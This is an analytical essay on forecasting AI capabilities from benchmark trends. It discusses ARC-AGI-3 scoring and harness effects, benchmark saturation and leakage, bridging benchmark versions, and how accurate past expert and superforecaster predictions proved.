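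Lifland and colleagues now compare several models of when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. The models' central dates range from February 2027, in a detailed model filtered to match METR's estimate, to mid-2028, in an extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work. The range is more informative than any single date, but most of these models rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's internal figures. An error in either source would shift several of the dates together, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

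Intervals should widen with distance, and by more than a fitted line suggests. Suppose that models scatter by 3 points around the trend and that the estimate of 15 points a year has a standard error of 3. The middle column below assumes that the true rate never changes. The last column lets it drift up or down by about 5 points a year over a typical year:

| Distance of forecast | Expected gain | 95% interval, fixed rate | 95% interval, drifting rate |
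|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 points | ± 7 | ± 7 |
| 1 year | 15 points | ± 8 | ± 10 |
| 2 years | 30 points | ± 13 | ± 21 |
| 5 years | 75 points | ± 30 | ± 70 |

The possibility that a trend will change speed barely widens the interval around a six-month forecast, but it more than doubles the width of a five-year one, which then runs from almost no progress to nearly twice the expected gain. An interval for the date of reaching a target should also be lopsided, extending further on the late side. If progress doubles in speed, a target two years away arrives one year early, but if progress slows to half speed, the target arrives two years late.

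## What happens when a benchmark fills up or is replaced?

Widening the forecast interval allows for a change in the speed of progress, but it still assumes that the test stays the same, which it often doesn't. Models reach the maximum score, questions leak into training data, benchmark makers release new versions, and testers find better ways to run the same model. Any of these can change the trend in scores even if ability keeps improving at the same rate.

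ARC-AGI-3 went through several of these changes in eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks, released it in March 2026. The benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, reports scores between 0.10% and 0.50% for the four frontier models at launch. The scoring rule makes low scores very likely, even for a model that completes some levels. If people typically need *h* moves to finish a level and a model needs *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that finished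 the first level of every game just within that limit would score 1/15 × 1/25, or 0.27%. One that finished every level in twice the human number of moves would score 25%, and one that matched people would score 100%. The score therefore hardly changes while models are learning to finish the opening levels, and then rises steeply.

For two months there was no upward trend to extend. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models 0.43% and 0.18%, both below the launch record. Around 1 June, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A straight line through 0.5% in late March and 1.5% in June reaches 95% in 2043. A line in logits does much better, but its forecast still depends heavily on when the forecaster draws it. The later scores here come from ARC Prize's *Results* page:

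| Record joined to the launch score | Forecast for 2 September | Forecast date for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, around 1 June (Claude Opus 4.8) | 6% | August 2027 |
| 7.8%, 9 July (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27% | January 2027 |
| 30.2%, 24 July (Claude Opus 5) | 65% | November 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. The June line's forecast for that date was wrong by a factor of ten, while the late-July line's was almost exactly right. But the late-July line gives 96% for 9 November, when the best score on the standard setup was 79%.

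Small differences between scores near the floor can shift a forecast by months. In the scores ARC Prize first published, as listed in Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%. In the April version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Starting the June line from 0.37% brings its 95% date forward by three months, to May 2027. The scores may have been revised partly because the human baseline changed. A critic quoted on Hacker News at launch described the baseline as the second-best human result, while the April paper uses roughly the median. That change should have raised every score, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must have changed too. For the previous version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful. A forecaster who followed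 that advice for ARC-AGI-3 would have had nothing to extrapolate until July.

### How much is the setup worth?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a different explanation for the low scores. The official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, while writing a sixth as much text.

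ARC Prize replied that using a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It had evidence that special software can make scores misleading. Before launch, it hired researchers to build software around a few public games, then tested that software on others. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, because they contain nothing specific to the games.

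Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and its "provider adapter" also preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computing the model spends on thinking:

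| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapter adds 36 points, or 3.7 logits. The standard record rose by about 1.1 logits a month between launch and early September, and at that pace it would take more than three months to rise as much as the adapter adds. Between September and November, the standard record rose only a third as fast, and at that pace the same gain would take about ten months.

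The setup can also change which model is ahead. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, behind the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, while ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. Both Astra scores are ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

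That page doesn't label the setups, so a reader sees a gain of 70 points in six weeks, from 30.16% in July to 99.95% in September. On the standard setup the gain was 32.5 points, so more than half of the apparent jump came from the change of software. Test conditions also changed within the standard series. ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt around the time of Opus 4.8's record to invite models to carry notes forward. Its testing limit was $10,000 then, while GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098.

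Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum also increased GPT-6 Astra's standard score by 45 points, or about two months of progress at the pace since launch. The July record may be too low because ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 only at high effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). But more computing doesn't always cost more. The low-effort run cost $38,166, probably because the model wasted more moves. On ARC-AGI-2, scores were more clearly linked to spending. In ARC Prize's 2025 review, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, while a system that repeatedly refined another model's answers scored 54% at $30 a task.

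According to a comment on Hacker News, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, had expected models to saturate it in about a year and took GPT-6 Astra's result to mean that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. His guess was better than the June trend line, and it could still prove right on the standard setup.

### Which scores reach the public

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published the 62.7% on the same day. Anyone collecting scores from developers' announcements would have recorded only the higher figure. Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score even when the setups are equally good. If five runs have independent random errors of 3 points, the best of them will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

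Missing results are harder to correct for. OpenAI published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. A developer can have many reasons for leaving out a benchmark, but if disappointing scores are left out more often than good ones, the published series rises too fast.

### Full, faulty and leaked tests

Between June and November 2026, ten models scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, ranged from 89.2% to 95.8%, so they were not equally capable. Other hard tests have also filled up. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

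Saturation makes forecasts less reliable even before scores reach the ceiling. In logits, a score's standard error is 1/√(*np*(1−*p*)), where *n* is the number of questions and *p* is the success rate. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.58 at 98.5%. If models gain 2 logits a year, the error grows from less than a month of progress at 50% to three and a half months at 98.5%. METR's time horizons have the same problem because the strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks.

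Faulty questions lower the highest attainable score, which can also make progress appear to slow. About 16% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. If models can't pass those problems by luck or memory, one that solves 95% of the sound problems scores about 80%, and one that solves 99% scores about 83%. The second model fails a fifth as many sound problems but scores only about three points higher. Under the same assumption, the record of 80.9% at the end of 2025 was about 96% of the attainable score.

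Leaks, by contrast, can raise scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The flaws were historical, so the models could have read about them in training. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on a version without the historical flaws. The new flaws may also be harder, so the 61-point drop may not be entirely due to leakage. Still, the original scores suggest that models have mastered the skill, even though GPT-6 Astra fails most of the time on the other version.

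Keeping the questions secret only partly protects a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, all without seeing the secret puzzles. As one piece of evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in training, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in ARC's files, which store colours as numbers, although the prompt never explained the code. This doesn't prove that anyone trained on the puzzles deliberately. ARC Prize responded by making ARC-AGI-3's private games markedly different from the public ones.

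### Joining an old version to a new one

The winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition fell from 53.5% in 2024 (*ARC-AGI-3*) to 24.03% in 2025 (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026) because the competition had moved from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, not because the entrants had become worse. In 2026 the winning score was 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

To join two versions into one series, a researcher can run the same models on both and fit a line:

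*g*(new score) = α + β *g*(old score)

Here *g* converts scores to a chosen scale, such as logits. If β is 1, the new version is harder or easier by a constant amount, and the old growth rate carries over. If β is 1.2, progress looks 20% faster on the new version for the same models.

In his August 2026 audit of the public evidence, Costa fitted this line to seven models that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task suite. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling time of seven months on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months. Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, but random errors in them lower the estimated slope, so the true slope may be somewhat higher.

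The answer can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (like the logit, but based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| Percentage score | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

These slopes can all describe the same relationship. If a new test is exactly one logit harder than the old one, models that scored 80% and 90% on the old test will score 60% and 77% on the new one. The gap between them is unchanged in logits but grows from 10 percentage points to 17. Logits are a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but six models are too few to show that they are the right one. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so it may not measure exactly the same ability.

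Both comparisons are too small to be very informative. Costa calculates that they had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 systems scored on both benchmarks for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's. The number needed also depends on which systems the researcher picks. Doubling the spread of their scores helps as much as quadrupling their number, so adding a few weak systems helps more than adding many similar strong ones. If a target is five doublings away and each doubling takes seven months, an undetected 10% departure moves the forecast date from 35 months away to 32, and a 25% departure moves it to 28.

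ARC Prize's results page shows that a bridge of this size is possible. It gives scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for 37 models, and 27 of them scored below 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the level at which that version stops separating models. In a line fitted to those 27, the ARC-AGI-2 score rises by 1.23 logits for each logit on ARC-AGI-1 (95% interval about 1.13 to 1.33), so progress looks faster on the second version.

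The relationship between scores on two versions of a benchmark may change from one year to the next. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored about the same on ARC-AGI-1, 53.5%, but 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chance could explain part of the difference, but developers had also had a year to train for ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are even less closely related to earlier results. GPT-5.6 beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 90.4%, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

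Tasks shared by two versions of a benchmark can link their results, just as models tested on both versions can. METR left 102 of its original 170 tasks unchanged in version 1.1, so a researcher could compare old and new models on those alone. This works only while the shared tasks have not leaked or become too easy, and it is impossible for ARC-AGI-3, which shares no tasks with its predecessors.

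### Seven systems out of 62

Costa originally set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute but gave up because the data on compute and METR time horizons covered mostly different systems. Of the 62 AI systems in his sample, he found compute estimates for 43 and time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Any curve linking compute to time horizons in this sample would therefore be based on seven closed models.

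Testing a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new suite would help with both problems. Their compute is usually known, and testers can still run them years later, after companies have withdrawn closed models from the same period.

The scores also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, the same concentration as 1.85 equally large sources. Results from one programme share its tasks and statistical model, so one mistake, or its correction, can shift many of them together, as METR's March 2026 correction did.

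The 73.2% describes only Costa's selected sample, though, which he doesn't present as a census of AI evaluation. He chose systems partly to connect compute with capability, which favours METR's data. The count may also overstate METR's weight. His record has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 models, which would make exactly 52 results, and METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

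## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Most forecasters start from the trend and adjust it for things the curve leaves out, so the accuracy of their forecasts depends on their judgement as well as on the trend. In a few cases, a purely mechanical forecast exists for the same benchmark and date, and comparing it with the adjusted forecast shows which was more accurate.

### One year ahead: the survey for 2025

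Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI, which analysed the outcomes a year later, describes most of them as fairly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

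Respondents could also add an 80% prediction interval to each forecast. The last column gives the share of these intervals that contained the outcome:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
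| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30 points, even if it had started from the higher scores that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open. On OSWorld, the respondents were also more accurate than a simple extrapolation. The best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year, and a logistic curve through those two points gives just over 50% for the end of 2025.

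The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck, because errors from before and after the o3 announcement offset each other. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, a score o3 passed before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the leaderboard has 138 people from before the announcement and 275 from after it.

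The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is also approximate. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

### Wrong starting values

The Cybench forecast was off by 20 points, the largest error among the benchmarks. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Some people hadn't extrapolated and just argued that the test was hard. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

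Extrapolating would not have helped much, though, since Pimpale and colleagues' February 2025 curve gave 66% for the following January. A more up-to-date starting score would have helped more. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast a rise from 35% to 62%, which is 1.1 logits, and the same rise in logits from 45% would give 71%. The outdated score could therefore account for nearly half of the error.

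On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents' forecast was 7 points too high. They argued that its coding tasks suited reasoning models and that developers were training specifically for the test. Epoch AI considers those arguments broadly right, so it found the miss puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but OpenAI has since judged about 16% of all the problems faulty.

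The starting score probably contributed to the error here too. The 71.7% for o3 counted the best of five attempts at each problem, but the survey's rules allowed only one. The record under those rules was 62%. Rising from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 logits, and the same gain from 62% gives 83%, close to the actual 80.9%. This check is rough because some respondents had started from the older figure of 55%.

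The revenue forecast also started from a baseline that was too low. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall arose because respondents underestimated growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold, while many respondents had extrapolated a doubling or tripling.

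Respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to quadruple, but the share rose by roughly half. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make the issue more prominent. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents picked a round number without much thought.

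The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. The rewrite did end a question about persuasion. These ratings depend partly on what a company decides to track, so forecasting them is a poor test of the ability to predict capability.

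### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its follow-up of September 2025, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were by then known. Four of them concerned AI tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

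| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters did worse than experts on all four, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole set of questions. A general reluctance to expect technological change can't explain these misses, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

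The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither algorithm. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

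This is the most direct comparison of judgement and mechanical extrapolation on record, but little of it concerns AI. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores don't fit either description, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the MATH score.

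Progress on MATH had already surprised forecasters over a shorter period. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score in mid-2022, which turned out to be 50.3%. In a discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the website had limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but thought 50.3% would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt found that experts had done pretty well on the next round, the reverse of his earlier impression.

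### Forecasts for 2026 that models overtook early

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

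Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 8.4 months takes 1.18 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as in METR's original trend since 2019. Applying the 4.3-month doubling time that METR had published in January would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. In this case, the forecasters would have done better to extrapolate the recent trend.

The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

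Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, but he forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale and nearly as large in logits (0.71 compared with 0.81). Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His later forecast that the 80% time horizon would be 6 hours at the end of 2026 still looked on track in October.

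Forecasters did worst on questions with no benchmark score to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and its ability to find new ideas.

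### Did Cotra correct too far?

Cotra, who had a good record after finishing third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours. In March, Cotra raised that guess to more than 100 hours, partly because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The model had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

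Later evidence fits the January forecast better. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, growth during December would add only about 20% to the 40 hours.

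However, neither forecast can be scored with much confidence. ErnestScribbler found that the measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

In January Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding 15.5 points, roughly a year's growth, to the record of 154, which gave 169. The record reached 174 in November. The 5-point error equals about four months of progress, and the error of 0.7 doublings in the time horizon forecast equals about three months. The two forecasts fell behind by similar amounts of time, though the index forecast looks much more accurate because it is in different units.

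Cotra also forecast whether AI would manage ten particular tasks by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems earning a perfect score at that year's Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, though nobody had yet seen an AI organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra warns that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

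### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many dated predictions, and nearly all those that failed in its first year were for faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a pace relative to the prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is a third of the predicted pace.

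The overall figure was about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. The 72% was probably o3's score. If so, this forecast had the same faulty starting point as the survey's. Revenue was the exception, as OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on the grading method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Taken over the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. These are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. On time horizons, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line they originally published, which contained an error.

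By the summer, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the grading, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified. The update lists public concern about AI as the biggest forecasting error, and the survey's respondents also had a large relative error on it.

*AI 2027* described what its authors considered roughly the most likely course of events, but they thought slower courses were more probable than faster ones, so the scenario was not their central forecast. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. The project's staff did well in the 2025 survey, where they gave medians. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and two colleagues were in the top 16.

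The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later after slow results in 2025. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they then wrote that coding progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected, so their error in 2025 did not predict the direction of their next one.

### Distance, quantity and direction

The record suggests that forecasts one year ahead are good if the speed of progress doesn't change and the starting score is right. Together, the 2025 survey and the 2022 tournament suggest that forecasts are good one year ahead and poor three years ahead. This is partly expected, because an error in a trend's slope causes larger errors further ahead, but the two exercises also had different participants, benchmarks and years. Other short forecasts failed badly. Most forecasts of the MATH score were wrong within a year, and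 models passed Todd's end-of-2026 figure for FrontierMath within about four months.

The direction of error also depends on what is being forecast, but not consistently. Open Philanthropy analysed AI forecasts on Metaculus and found that people had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by little enough that chance could explain it. More recent forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

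Most of the large errors in benchmark forecasts have been underestimates. They cluster in periods when progress had recently sped up and forecasters were still giving weight to the older, slower trend. The main overestimates, on SWE-bench Verified, came from people who knew that the benchmark was a favourite target for developers and expected scores to approach the maximum.

These results come from far fewer independent cases than it seems, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. A forecaster who is wrong about one benchmark therefore tends to be wrong about the others. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks provide only as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones.

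If the tournament's four AI outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. That would be very strong evidence that both groups had misjudged AI. But if a single period of fast progress could cause all four, the combined probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. At 8.6%, the result would be only moderately unlikely, and even well-calibrated forecasters sometimes see such events happen.

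### Were the intervals too narrow?

On the survey's five benchmarks, an average of 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome. This calibration looks almost perfect, and much better than that of forecasters in other fields. On revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome, so respondents were clearly overconfident.

But the 81% is weak evidence of good calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes. When an outcome is close to the median forecast, most intervals contain it even if they are too narrow. On FrontierMath, the outcome was within a point of the median, yet almost a quarter of the intervals missed it. Only about 35% to 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful forecasters. The 86% for OSWorld may also be based on the outcome of 66.3% that Epoch AI later corrected.

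Single forecasters who scored themselves on several questions did worse. Todd reviewed five panel forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and models far exceeded the other two forecasts. Five questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but both misses were underestimates, as forecasters' errors have most often been.

Another year's outcomes would be better evidence of forecasters' accuracy than more respondents would, since all respondents are judged by the same few results. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its respondents had seen how the first survey's forecasts turned out, so their answers will also test whether forecasters learn from the previous year's errors.

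## Does a forecast score say what models will do in real work?

The surveys and tournaments tested whether people could predict benchmark scores. Employers and governments usually care more about what models will do at work, and a forecast that gets the score exactly right can still mislead them about that. Each of METR's time-horizon tasks, for example, is self-contained, has clear success criteria and comes with a program that marks the result. An employee's work rarely has all these features. It draws on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and nobody can write a program that decides whether a research plan was good.

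METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Tasks that are easy to mark are also easy to train on, because a developer can let a model try thousands of similar problems and reward whatever passes the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that automatic marking biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. If so, benchmarks mostly sample the work that training improves most.

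Benchmark results can also understate what models do. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The software was imperfect but, as Cotra points out, better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

### How often agents succeed inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finish tasks for its own researchers without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

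OpenAI described its approach in an earlier post on 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI agent to classify the researchers' sessions and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the rate in either direction. For example, if researchers tend to abandon sessions that are going badly, many failures may never get a clear outcome.

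Counting only unassisted successes also cuts the success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks by more than half, because more than half of the successes in the six months before the September post involved at least one human intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same post that it had built an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

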